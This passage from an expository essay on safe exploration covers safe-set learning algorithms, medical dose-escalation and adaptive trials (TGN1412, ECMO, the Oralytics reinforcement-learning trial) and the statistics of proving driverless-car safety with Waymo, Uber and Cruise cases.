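Yang and colleagues' algorithm alternates between finding the largest feasible zone under the current model and using data from inside that zone to rule out possible movements elsewhere. It ends at what they call an equilibrium, where the zone can't grow without a better model and the model can't improve without a larger zone. They prove that without some assumption of continuity the zone can't grow at all, because data from inside it would carry no information about anything outside.

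One of their tests simulated a simple object with a position and a speed, for which the true constant is 1.73.

| Assumed constant | Rounds before exploration stopped | Share of the truly feasible zone found |
|---|---|---|
| 1.73 | 8 | 100% |
| 1.90 | 10 | 100% |
| 2.00 | 2 | 1.08% |
| 2.50 | 1 | 0.84% |

Overestimating the constant by 10% did no lasting harm, but overestimating it by 16% left the agent with about 1% of the zone. For a simulated pendulum, raising the constant from 3 to 4 cut the share found from 52% to under 9%.

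They did not test a constant that was too small, although that is the dangerous error. When the true value is unknown, they suggest starting high and lowering the estimate until exploration gives a reasonable result, without going below the true value. But nothing shows the developer when the estimate has reached the true value. A developer who lowers the constant whenever exploration stalls is more likely to end up with one that permits exploration, whether or not it is correct.

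Yang and colleagues describe a way to estimate the constant from the steepest changes in existing records. But records from inside a safe region show only how steep the function is there. If bleeding risk rises slowly up to three units and sharply afterwards, a constant estimated from records below three units will be too small for four, however many records there are.

A starting region that is too small can stop exploration too. In the same position-and-speed test, the researchers gave the agent exact knowledge of a small region around the centre. The agent found 0.44% of the feasible zone when that region had a radius of 1, and all of it when they doubled the radius. A larger starting region requires more prior evidence, so the method works best where people already know a good deal.

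A badly calibrated model does the same damage as a constant that is too small. Suppose a designer sets a safety margin of about 4.26 standard deviations, which normally distributed errors would exceed only once in 100,000 trials. If the model understates the standard deviation by half, the margin is only 2.13 true standard deviations, and errors will exceed it about once in 60 trials. Over 1,000 trials, the designer would expect a 1% chance of one catastrophe, but there would be about 16 on average.

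Asking for a smaller failure probability gives little protection against this. In Murali and colleagues' formula, lowering δ from 5% to 1 in 100,000 widens the noise part of the margin by only about a third after ten measurements, because δ appears inside a logarithm. If every assumption holds, that change makes failure 5,000 times less likely. In practice, a failure is much more likely to come from a wrong L or unusual noise, and δ covers neither. The stated probability is best read as the chance of bad luck when the assumptions are true. A plant's fixed operating limits apply whatever the model predicts, so they can protect against mistakes that δ doesn't cover.

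### Safe actions that stay out of reach

Even with the right constant and a well-calibrated model, these methods find only what they can reach through safe steps. Prajapat and colleagues limit their guarantee to policies connected to the ones the agent already knows to be safe. Yang and colleagues expect exploration to fill only the part of the feasible zone that contains the starting point. The system could explore a separate part only if somebody started it there.

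Many turbines vibrate strongly at a certain speed, called a critical speed, and run smoothly below and above it. Suppose a controller starts below the critical speed and may use only speeds at which steady running keeps vibration within a set limit. It will certify speeds up to the edge of the dangerous band and stop. The speeds above the band may be safe and more efficient, but the controller can't reach them without passing through speeds it isn't allowed to use.

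Engineers do run such turbines above their critical speed, by accelerating through the band before the vibration builds up. They know from theory and from other machines that the higher speeds are safe and how quickly the turbine has to pass through the band. A controller could use this knowledge if someone added the higher range to its starting safe set and gave it a tested way of getting there. Otherwise, it would treat those speeds like any others it can't certify, and its own data would never show that they are safe.

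## Medicine: trying treatments on patients under trial rules

A researcher can use calculated limits to judge how much risk an experiment carries, but not whether anyone may impose that risk on a person. Medical researchers have faced this question openly for decades. They knowingly give people drugs that may harm them, and they defend this on the grounds that they fix rules in advance to limit the harm and that the people who bear the risk agree to it.

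Horstmann and colleagues (2005) reviewed 460 early cancer trials with nearly 12,000 patients. About one patient in 200 died from the toxic effects of treatment, and about one in ten had tumours that shrank substantially or disappeared.

### Raising the dose three patients at a time

The first trial of a cancer drug in people usually looks for the highest dose they can tolerate. The traditional method is the 3+3 rule. Doctors give three patients a low dose and count how many have a serious toxic reaction:

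- If none does, the next three patients get the next dose up.
- If one does, three more patients get the same dose, and the trial moves up only if none of them has a reaction.
- If two or more do, at either stage, escalation stops and doctors recommend the dose below.

If a dose is toxic in a share p of patients, the chance that it passes is

(1 − p)³ + 3p(1 − p)² × (1 − p)³.

The first term is the chance of no reactions in three patients, and the second is the chance of one reaction followed by three patients without any.

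| True rate of serious toxicity | Chance that the dose passes |
|---|---|
| 10% | 91% |
| 20% | 71% |
| 30% | 49% |
| 50% | 17% |

The rule is lenient because six patients provide little evidence. After three patients without a reaction, the 95% upper limit on the toxicity rate is still 63%. This lack of evidence can also make trials stop too early. Suppose five doses are toxic in 5%, 10%, 20%, 30% and 50% of patients. About 31% of trials will give at least one patient the highest dose, and about 37% will recommend one of the two lowest doses or none. If the drug works only at higher doses, the trials that recommend a low dose or none protect their own patients but leave later patients with a dose too weak to help, or with no treatment.

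### Learning from every dose at once

O'Quigley, Pepe and Fisher (1990) proposed the continual reassessment method, which uses a model to combine the results from all doses. The doctors first choose a target, such as toxicity in 30% of patients, and guess the toxicity rate sᵢ of each dose. A common version then assumes that the true rate at dose i is

sᵢ^θ,

where θ is a single unknown number. If θ is 1, the guesses are right, and a smaller θ means that the drug is more toxic than expected. After each patient or small group, the software updates its estimate of θ and recommends the dose with an estimated rate closest to the target.

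If the guesses are the rates for the five doses above, the software recommends the fourth dose when θ is 1. If early reactions lower the estimate of θ to 0.75, the estimated reaction rates become about 11%, 18%, 30%, 41% and 59%, so the software recommends the third dose instead. A reaction at one dose changes the estimates for every dose, including those nobody has taken.

The original version could start at a middle dose and skip levels on the way up, which alarmed many doctors. Later versions usually start at the lowest dose and go up one level at a time. In simulations by Iasonos and colleagues (2008), the method was more accurate than the 3+3 rule in almost all cases, except when the right dose was among the lowest. Doctors were still slow to adopt such designs. Rogatko and colleagues (2007) found them in only 20 of 1,235 early cancer trials.

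The continual reassessment method is a learning system that sets drug doses in people, although doctors can overrule it. It is greedy, so it can get stuck like the greedy software described earlier. Azriel, Mandel and Rinott (2011) proved that no design of this kind can guarantee settling on the right dose in every scenario.

### TGN1412 and the first dose

On 13 March 2006, eight healthy men at a London hospital took part in the first human trial of TGN1412, an antibody meant to treat immune diseases and leukaemia. Six received the drug and two a placebo, at intervals of about ten minutes. Within 90 minutes of the dose, all six who received the drug had a violent immune reaction, and their organs began to fail. All survived after intensive care, but one lost parts of his fingers and toes.

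The dose was 500 times smaller than one that had done monkeys no apparent harm. Eastwood and colleagues (2010) later explained why this margin gave no protection. The drug acts on CD28, a molecule present on a certain type of human immune cell but missing from the same cells in the monkeys. Lowering the dose could not correct the trial researchers' mistaken assumption that similar animals would respond similarly.

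A British expert group recommended that researchers give a new high-risk drug to one person first and wait long enough to see any reaction before treating the next. It also recommended that they consider the smallest dose likely to have any effect in people, as well as the largest dose that seemed harmless in animals. European guidance adopted both ideas in 2007.

If the hospital had waited two hours after giving the first man TGN1412, five others would have escaped injury. Staggering doses helps most when a drug harms nearly everyone who takes it. If a drug harms one person in ten, treating six people together injures 0.6 of them on average. Treating them one at a time and stopping at the first injury only reduces that average to 0.47.

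The harm also has to appear during the wait. In a French trial in 2016, healthy volunteers took the drug BIA 10-2474 daily. One man went into hospital on the evening of the fifth day, and staff gave five others their next dose the following morning. The first man died, and several of the others suffered neurological harm. The trial had followed the usual practice of raising the dose gradually, and earlier groups had taken lower doses without such injuries.

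### The ECMO trial and its single control patient

Dose escalation is a way to find a tolerable dose. Comparing treatments usually requires a randomised trial, which typically assigns half the patients to each treatment throughout. Response-adaptive randomisation instead assigns more of the incoming patients to the treatment that is doing better, much as a bandit algorithm does.

Bartlett and colleagues used this approach in a trial published in 1985. Newborns with severe lung failure received either conventional ventilation or extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO), in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. The doctors followed a "play-the-winner" rule, which works like drawing balls from an urn that starts with one ball for each treatment. A ball drawn at random decides the next baby's treatment and then goes back in the urn. If the baby survives, the urn gains a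 ball for that treatment, and if the baby dies, it gains one for the other.

The first baby got ECMO and survived, and the second got conventional treatment and died. The urn then held three balls for ECMO and one for conventional treatment, and the odds of being assigned ECMO rose with each further survivor. All ten later babies received ECMO and lived, bringing the total to 11 survivors out of 11 on ECMO.

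Critics objected that a single control patient could not show that ECMO was better. If the treatments were equally good and exactly one of the 12 babies was going to die, the chance that it would be the one on conventional treatment was 1 in 12. Statisticians published very different measures of significance for the same results, depending on how they accounted for the urn.

The doctors were only slightly unlucky to get so few controls. If ECMO always succeeded and conventional treatment always failed, every result would add a ball for ECMO, so the chance of conventional treatment would be 1/2 for the first baby, 1/3 for the second and 1/13 for the twelfth. Added up over all twelve babies, these chances give an average of about 2.2 controls. A better new treatment would make the trial less convincing, because fewer babies would be assigned to the conventional treatment for comparison.

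A second trial, at two Boston hospitals (O'Rourke and colleagues, 1989), assigned babies to conventional treatment or ECMO in roughly equal numbers until four had died on one treatment. Four of ten babies died on conventional treatment and none of nine on ECMO. Every baby after that received ECMO, and 19 of 20 survived. Royall (1991) argued that the doctors already had enough reason to prefer ECMO and should not have assigned any baby to the alternative. Others remained unconvinced, and a British trial with 185 babies followed. About a third of the babies in its ECMO group died, compared with nearly 60% in the other group.

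The 1985 trial picked the right treatment but gave a poor idea of how well it worked. Because its evidence was weak, dozens more babies received the worse treatment in later trials, a harm that could not appear in the 1985 trial's own records.

Less extreme versions have milder drawbacks. A trial that assigns 80% of patients to one treatment needs about 312 patients to measure a difference as precisely as an evenly divided trial of 200. About 62 patients get the less favoured treatment, instead of 100, but patients outside the trial wait longer for the answer. If the early results favour the worse treatment, about 250 patients get it.

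Changes over time can also distort the comparison. Suppose two treatments are equally good, but better nursing raises survival from 60% among the first 100 patients to 70% among the next 100. If the trial gives treatment B to half of the first group and 80% of the second, survival will be about 66% on B and 63% on A. Comparing patients from the same period avoids this error but leaves fewer patients on A for the comparison.

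### Equipoise when the estimates diverge

A doctor owes each patient the best available care, which seems to rule out letting chance decide the treatment. Freedman's *Equipoise and the Ethics of Clinical Research* (1987) gave the most influential answer. Freedman proposed that a trial requires clinical equipoise, meaning honest disagreement among expert doctors about which treatment is better. This condition can survive early results, whereas a requirement that the evidence be exactly balanced would end the trial after the first few. An individual doctor may prefer one treatment and still enrol patients, because she knows that colleagues she respects would choose differently.

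A learning algorithm seems to break this condition, because it calculates which treatment is probably better and acts on the result. Suppose six of ten patients have done well on treatment A and four of ten on B. An algorithm that started by rating the two equally would now calculate about an 80% chance that A is better. If it uses Thompson sampling, it has about a 20% chance of giving the next patient B, the treatment it rates as probably worse.

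One reply is that equipoise depends on what doctors believe, and few would change their practice because of two extra successes in ten. The algorithm does favour one treatment, but only weakly. Another reply is that an evenly divided trial produces the same information but keeps it from the people assigning treatments. If the results favour A, giving B to half the patients is no kinder than giving it to a fifth.

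These replies become weaker as results accumulate. After 60 successes in 100 patients on A and 40 in 100 on B, the chance that B is better falls to about 2 in 1,000. Thompson sampling would then almost never assign B. But designers often set a minimum probability for each treatment to keep the data useful, and a 20% minimum would still give B to one patient in five. By then many doctors would also prefer A, so neither reply would justify the minimum.

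Miller and Brody (2003) rejected equipoise altogether. They argued that research is a different activity from care, and that a trial is ethical if it does not exploit the participants and its risks are reasonable given the value of the knowledge. A justification like this is needed for the TGN1412 trial, because its participants were healthy men who had no treatments to choose between and could expect no medical benefit.

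That makes consent more important. A competent adult can reasonably accept a risk for other people's benefit, as volunteer firefighters do, if she understands it and can leave. Newborn babies depend on their parents to decide for them, often within hours. In the Boston trial, doctors asked for consent only from the parents of babies assigned to ECMO, so the other parents did not know that their child was part of an experiment. The investigators wanted to spare them distress, but this left them unable to accept the risk on their child's behalf.

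In an adaptive trial, later participants have a better chance of getting the better treatment, so anyone who can safely wait has a reason to let others enroll first. Researchers would have to explain this in an honest consent form.

Rules and consent can therefore make some deliberate risks acceptable, mainly when the people taking them are adults who understand the risks and the knowledge is worth having. Rules and consent can't make up for a bad estimate of the risk. The men who took TGN1412 had signed consent forms, but the forms and the dose were both based on the same mistaken reading of the animal tests.

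### Who decides when to stop

Large trials usually have a data monitoring board, an independent committee that sees results that are hidden from the doctors and patients. It can recommend stopping the trial if a treatment is harmful, clearly better, or unlikely to show any benefit. The British ECMO trial stopped recruiting early on its board's advice.

Looking often at the data makes false alarms more likely. If two treatments are equally good and a board tests for a difference five times, each time with a 5% chance of error, it will wrongly find one in about 14% of trials. Stopping rules correct for this by requiring more evidence early on. Under the widely used O'Brien-Fleming rule with five looks, the difference must exceed about 4.6 standard errors at the first look and 2.04 at the last. Boards generally accept weaker evidence to stop a trial for harm.

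Delay weakens a stopping rule just as it weakens staggered dosing. A rule that ends a trial at the third death limits deaths to three only if each patient's outcome is known before the next patient starts treatment. If outcomes take a month and the hospital enrols ten patients a month, about ten more patients will start treatment in the month before the third death stops the trial.

### A learning algorithm that explored on people

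In the trial of Oralytics, a phone app that encourages people to brush their teeth, software did the exploring. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes the trial, which enrolled 79 patients from dental clinics in Los Angeles between September 2023 and July 2024. Twice a day for 70 days, the app's algorithm decided whether to send each person a message, such as feedback on their brushing. An electric toothbrush recorded how they brushed.

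The score was the number of seconds spent brushing minus the number spent pressing too hard, capped at 180. The algorithm subtracted a penalty for messages likely to make later ones less effective, because people who get too many tend to ignore them. It updated its policy every Sunday using everyone's data, since 140 decisions per person were too few to learn much about each individual.

According to *Oralytics Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the Oralytics algorithm's starting estimates came from a pilot study with only nine participants. In the main trial, the algorithm was to use those estimates alone until the first weekly update after the fifteenth person had joined.

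The algorithm was a form of Thompson sampling that could never become certain. It estimated x, the benefit of sending a message in the person's current situation, and converted it into a probability with the function

ρ(x) = L_min + (L_max − L_min) / (1 + c·e^(−bx))^k.

Here b, c and k set the shape of the curve, and ρ stays between L_min and L_max for any value of x. The algorithm averaged ρ over the plausible values of x and sent a message with that probability. The limits built positivity into the policy by keeping the probability away from 0 and 1. Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues (2024) explain in *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* that this was done so that researchers would have enough data to answer scientific questions later.

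Simulations in *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care* (2022) kept probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9. *reBandit* (2024) reports that MiWaves, a similar app for young adults who use cannabis, kept its probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8.

### What broke, and what the algorithm learned

The designers also planned for failures. Each morning, the software prepared a schedule for the rest of the person's 70 days, so that the phone could use an old schedule if a new one didn't arrive. If the software couldn't prepare a schedule, each message had a 50% chance of being sent. If data were missing or garbled, the software stored them but did not learn from them.

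All three fallbacks were needed. The algorithm's server went down in November 2023, affecting 23 people, and again in January 2024, affecting 24. On three other occasions, the software couldn't read its database and used coin tosses instead. A separate fault saved seven participants' data incorrectly, which left 72 participants for analysis.

Some of the trouble came from the program that connected the algorithm to the phones. It did not wait long enough for the algorithm's responses and sent some participants blank schedules. Staff noticed early in the trial that very few people had messages scheduled. *Effective monitoring of online AI decision-making algorithms in just-in-time adaptive interventions* (Trella, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) reports that in MiWaves, which enrolled 122 people, one participant received the decision meant for another after staff removed some fraudulent participants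 without passing the change on to the algorithm.

To test whether the algorithm had learned anything, Trella and colleagues reran the trial 500 times in a simulator for each of 16 situations, with messages set to have no average effect in that situation. They then checked whether the algorithm's estimates in the real trial had moved further than chance would explain. Messages appeared to help in the evening when people had brushed poorly, had received few messages and had not opened the app the day before. They appeared not to help in the morning when people were already brushing well, had received more messages and had opened the app.

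In a third situation, the estimated benefit rose steadily during the trial, but the simulations produced similar rises by chance. Anyone watching only that estimate would probably have thought the algorithm was learning.

This is evidence that the system learned, but not yet that it improved dental health. The trial had no comparison group without the app. Its registered primary aim, given in *Micro-Randomized Trial to Optimize Digital Oral Health Behavior Change Interventions (DCBI)*, was to find out whether sending a message improves brushing, and Trella and colleagues left that analysis for separate work.

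The messages were also often late. *Learning When to Intervene on Habitual Behaviors* (Gullapalli, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that brushing came first in 47.6% of the 1,808 half-days in which a person both brushed and received a message. The trial had timed messages using the brushing times people gave at the start, and exploring whether to send a message could not reveal that the timing was wrong.

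A follow-up trial now uses predictions of when each person will brush. Among its first 20 participants, the predicted schedule placed a message in the three hours before brushing 59% of the time, compared with 49% for a schedule based on the times people had given. *Personalized Digital Behavior Change Interventions to Optimize Oral Hygiene Behaviors*, Tundra Space's copy of a registry entry, lists a randomised trial of 230 people running until September 2027. Only one group in that trial gets the personalised messages.

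### Why the same design would not suit a drug

Oralytics could explore freely because both of its actions were nearly harmless. The worst likely result of a bad decision was an annoyed participant or a missed reminder. Several of its safety features depend on this low risk.

A coin toss is a sensible fallback when choosing whether to send a message, but not when choosing between two doses of insulin. Setting a minimum probability for each action is also unsuitable for choosing doses. With 79 people and 140 decisions each, a minimum of 0.1 means taking each action at least 1,106 times on average, whatever the algorithm has learned. If one action were a dose that caused an extra serious bleed in 1% of uses, the minimum would cause about 11 extra serious bleeds. The researchers also assumed, in the simulator they built from the trial data, that a message could never make brushing worse, which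 would be an unreasonable assumption for a drug.

Trella and colleagues note that when an action may have side effects, as a drug may, a trial has to restrict the available actions according to each patient's condition. This protects patients, but the algorithm learns nothing directly about the forbidden actions.

Some systems that set drug doses have gone through prospective trials. Wang and colleagues (2023) tested an insulin-dosing policy on 16 hospital patients with type 2 diabetes. Average blood sugar fell from 11.1 to 8.6 millimoles per litre, but the trial had no comparison group, and blood sugar often falls during a hospital stay anyway. The algorithm had learned its policy from earlier records, and the trial tested that policy rather than training it further.

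The bionic pancreas learns while treating the patient. It starts with only the person's weight, then adjusts its insulin doses using readings from a glucose sensor. In a 13-week randomised trial (Russell and colleagues, 2022), 219 people used it and 107 continued their usual care. Average HbA1c, a measure of blood sugar over several months, fell from 7.9% to 7.3% with the device and stayed at 7.7% without it. Severe episodes of low blood sugar were more frequent with the device, at 17.7 against 10.8 per 100 person-years, though the difference could easily be due to chance.

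The device adjusts the insulin dose to bring blood sugar closer to a target, not to find out what another dose would do, so it isn't exploring in the sense used here. It still learns a great deal because meals and exercise vary on their own, the sensor takes a reading every few minutes, and a patient can usually correct a small overdose by eating sugar. A drug for preventing strokes gives no such quick signal, since a patient may take the wrong dose for years before anything happens.

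### What regulators ask of adaptive trials

The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which drug regulators and companies agree common standards, endorsed E20, a draft guideline on adaptive trial designs, on 25 June 2025. The guideline covers confirmatory trials, which provide the main evidence that a drug works. ICH's *Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025) acknowledges that such designs could speed up drug development without lowering scientific standards. According to the European Medicines Agency's *ICH E20 adaptive designs for clinical trials*, the guideline allows researchers to make changes they specified beforehand, based on an interim analysis. It also discusses Bayesian methods.

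*ICH E20 Draft Guideline on Adaptive Design for Clinical Trials* reports that the EU comment period ended on 30 November 2025. ACRO, a trade association for companies that run trials, told EMA in its comments that the lack of an international guideline had hindered innovative research. In January 2026, the FDA published a separate draft on using Bayesian methods in drug trials. Most adaptive allocation rules use Bayesian methods to estimate which treatment is better, but a regulator can accept these methods for analysing a trial without endorsing the rules. Neither draft is binding.

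The FDA's final guidance on adaptive designs (2019) cautiously favours response-adaptive randomisation. It accepts that the method need not increase false positives if the analysis accounts for it, and advises that it works best when outcomes arrive quickly. Outcomes did arrive quickly in the ECMO trial, since doctors soon knew whether a baby had survived, but the trial still ended with only one baby in the control group.

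Oralytics specified its algorithm before the trial by fixing the learning rule and letting only the policy change each week. Trella and colleagues explain that their funding required them to register the design in advance, so they had to avoid improvised changes to the algorithm. That is one reason they wrote the fallbacks into the design instead of leaving engineers to decide what to do when the server failed.

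All these rules apply to declared trials. A hospital that let its dosing software vary doses at random in ordinary care, to improve the next month's doses, would also be experimenting on patients. It might call this quality improvement rather than research, and although the risk to patients would be the same, in the United States that label can determine whether the rules on consent apply.

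## Vehicles: detecting rare harm on public roads

A company that puts driverless cars on public roads exposes everyone nearby to risk and, unlike a hospital running a trial, doesn't know in advance who those people are. Deaths are so rare that a large fleet can drive for months without causing any, so the company may not be able to measure how often its cars kill people until they have killed some. Whether it can learn enough before then depends mostly on how many miles the measurement takes.

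### Miles without a death

Suppose every mile carries the same small probability p of a death. The chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np). The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance of happening:

e^(−np) = 0.05, so np = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3, and p ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three, and several earlier figures came from it.

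According to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026), the fatality rate for human drivers in the United States has been about 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million miles since 2014. To show a rate below one per 100 million miles, a fleet has to drive 300 million miles without a death, or 474 million miles with only one.

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated how long this would take a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. They used a death rate for human drivers of 1.09 per 100 million miles.

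| What the fleet has to show about deaths | Miles | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, if nobody dies | 275 million | 12.5 |
| Rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 400 |
| Rate 20% lower than the human one, with an 80% chance of detecting it | 11 billion | 500 |

"Driving to Safety" (2016) concluded that test driving alone could not show that self-driving cars were safe before they went on sale. At the time, Google's fleet had 55 cars and had driven about 1.3 million miles.

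Fleets are now larger than that assumption. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, more than 90 million of them in the first half of that year. Larger improvements also take fewer miles to detect. If the cars halved the death rate, detecting the change would take about 1.1 billion miles by Kalra and Paddock's formula. Waymo could reach that total in four or five more years at its recent pace.

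### What the driverless miles show

Injuries are common enough to measure much sooner. Waymo puts the rate for human drivers on comparable streets at 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, so by the rule of three, one million miles without an injury crash would be evidence of a lower rate. The table gives approximate counts from Waymo's published figures to June 2026. The intervals use the exact Poisson method and treat the human rate as known.

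| Crashes | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% (79 to 85) |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% (77 to 85) |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% (85 to 99) |

Waymo's own researchers make this comparison, using methods they have published in peer-reviewed papers. Their data on Waymo's crashes come from reports the company must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. The human figures come from police records and mileage in the same counties, weighted towards the areas where Waymo's cars drive most. The researchers raise the human injury figure to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. They don't adjust the other two outcomes for underreporting, which probably favours the human drivers.

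Insurance claims provide a partial check because they don't depend on police reports. A study by the insurer Swiss Re with Waymo covered 25.3 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises the study as finding 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims for Waymo than for the overall driving population. The reductions were nearly as large relative to recent cars with modern driver assistance.

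Differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance, but they apply only to the conditions Waymo drove in. The comparison leaves out freeways, includes little or no snow and doesn't adjust for the time of day. It is also weak evidence about other developers' cars. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) found that in San Francisco, driverless cars from Cruise, then owned by General Motors, crashed more often per mile than Waymo's.

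Waymo gives no separate result for deaths, because it has not driven enough miles to detect a difference. It can't use the rule of three either, because that requires zero fatal crashes. In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and a person in another car died. Even if that were the only fatal crash, the upper limit on the rate would be about 1.7 per 100 million miles, which is too close to the human rate to show a difference. A low injury rate makes a low death rate likely, but a new kind of failure could be unusually deadly without adding much to the injury count.

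### What old miles say about new software

No single version of the software drove all those miles. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) states the strict rule that test miles support a claim about reliability only for the version that drove them. Suppose a fleet drives 4 million miles a week and gets new software every six weeks. Each version then drives 24 million miles, and even if no one dies, the upper limit on its death rate is 12.5 per 100 million miles, about ten times the human rate. If someone does die, the company will presumably change the software, and *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) points out that this could make the data on the death obsolete.

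Throwing away all the old miles would be too strict, because most updates change only part of the system. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) calculates what they are worth to an assessor who believes that the new version is no worse than the old one but isn't certain. The target is 95% confidence in a rate of at most 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. In the example, strong prior evidence about the old version's design lets it reach the target after 69 million miles without a death, instead of 275 million. The new version then needs the following death-free miles of its own:

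- None, if the assessor is certain that it is no worse.
- About 19 million, if the assessor has a 1% doubt.
- About 170 million, if the assessor has a 20% doubt.

The last figure is higher than the 69 million for the old version because the assessor had good evidence about the old design itself, but has only a comparison to go on for the new one. These are worst-case calculations, so they give the miles needed to guard against overconfidence. A less cautious assessor would require fewer.

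Even a change of season can weaken the evidence from a car's past driving, though its software stays the same. In a numerical example in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026), an assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter. At that level of confidence, 1,000 winter driving scenarios without a failure can replace only about 120 summer ones.

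Waymo pools data from all its software releases, as researchers have long pooled data from several manufacturers to study automatic braking. The pooled result is good evidence that Waymo's way of approving software has worked so far, but much weaker evidence about the latest release. If an update tripled the rate of serious crashes from its present level of about one per 90 million miles, there would still be about a 45% chance of no serious crash in the next 24 million miles. A long record of improvement wouldn't reveal the problem either, because a trend can continue on average while a particular update makes things worse.

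### Where the experimenting happens

Waymo tests each candidate release against acceptance criteria before the cars use it. It also writes a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is not unreasonable. Tesla also releases its driving software in numbered versions. Both companies deploy frozen policies. As far as Waymo's published account shows, a car that meets an odd junction doesn't try an unusual manoeuvre to see what happens.

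A company can update its vehicles quickly after an incident. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo slowed but failed to stop before a flooded stretch of road in Texas. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026) reports that Waymo added bad-weather restrictions the same day, and all 3,791 vehicles in the later recall had received an interim update by then.

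Waymo starts exploring where mistakes do little harm. When it had driven its first million driverless miles, Waymo (2023) also relied on reconstructions of fatal crashes and on collision-avoidance tests. It usually enters a new city with people at the wheel, as in Tokyo in 2025, and removes them later. It expanded to freeways after surface streets. This resembles growing a safe set, except that the company judges whole cities, road types and kinds of weather instead of single actions. Sending driverless cars onto freeways partly to learn how they perform there is exploration, even though the cars don't try out actions as experiments while driving.

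The set can also shrink. Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* (2026) reports at least 13 cases of Waymo cars driving into closed freeway construction zones, after which the company restricted freeway driving. In November 2026, California barred the cars from its freeways over incidents of this kind. According to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, Waymo then stopped using freeways nationwide. The company said the closed-lane events had caused no collisions or injuries.

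### Re-simulating a recorded event

When a safety driver takes over, nobody sees what the software would have done next. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020), which covers 6.1 million miles driven with trained safety drivers, uses simulation to estimate it. Engineers start from the recorded positions and speeds of everyone involved, let the software continue as if the driver had done nothing, and count any collision that follows. Of the 47 collisions in the paper, 29 happened only in simulation.

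A recording shows how other people reacted to what the car did, but not how they would have reacted if it had behaved differently. Suppose one car is following another 20 metres behind, both travelling at 15 metres per second. In the recording the front car kept going, and engineers want to know what would have happened if it had braked hard, at 6 metres per second squared. If the simulator replays the rear car's recorded path, that car drives into the front one. If the simulator instead assumes that the rear driver reacts after one second and brakes equally hard, the rear car stops 5 metres short. With a reaction time of 1.5 seconds, it hits the front car at about 5.5 metres per second. The recording can't show how quickly that driver would have reacted.

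Engineers have to make similar assumptions about whether a pedestrian would have stopped, stepped back or run, and whether an oncoming driver would have swerved. The estimate is most reliable over the first second or so, before anyone has time to respond.

The same method can test the software in crashes that human drivers had. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and found that its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. The first result is less impressive, since software that obeys speed limits and red lights will rarely start such a crash. The second is better evidence of the software's ability to respond.

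A comparison with a simulated human also depends on the speed at which the simulated driver starts. In January 2026, a Waymo in Santa Monica hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked vehicle near a school. The car braked from 17 miles per hour to under 6 before the impact, and Waymo said that an attentive human driver would have hit the child harder. If the simulated driver also starts at 17 miles per hour, the comparison ignores the possibility that a careful person would have driven more slowly past the school.

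Some simulators create traffic instead of replaying it, so they can search for dangers that nobody has recorded. *TeraSim* (2025) tested Autoware Universe, an open-source driving system, in about 6,000 simulated runs and estimated 4.2 crashes per 1,000 miles. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested the same system in simulation and on a closed track. They estimated 3.0 crashes per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate, and found several kinds of unsafe situation that they hadn't known about. These tests showed that the system was unfit for the road without hitting any member of the public. Passing such a test would be weaker evidence, because the test can miss some kinds of mistake. For the *TeraSim* crash estimate, the simulator gave the software the exact position of every other vehicle,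 so the test could not reveal mistakes in recognising them.

### Tempe, San Francisco and Austin

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software repeatedly changed its classification of her between vehicle, bicycle and other, and discarded her previous movements each time, so it did not predict that she would cross the car's path. It also made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk, and the safety driver was looking at her phone.

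Simulation could have revealed the software fault if the simulator had fed the car realistic sensor data and someone had thought to include a pedestrian crossing there. Volvo, which built the car, later simulated the crash with its own emergency braking, which Uber had switched off. The simulated car avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variants and slowed to below 10 miles per hour in the rest. But a simulation of the software would not have included a bored supervisor. Uber's testing relied on her to catch the software's mistakes, and it became harder for her to keep watching as the software seemed more reliable.

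In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which braked but struck her. The Cruise car's software misclassified the collision as a side impact. The car then pulled over, as programmed for side impacts, and dragged her underneath it for about 6 metres. Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars to change how they behaved after a collision.

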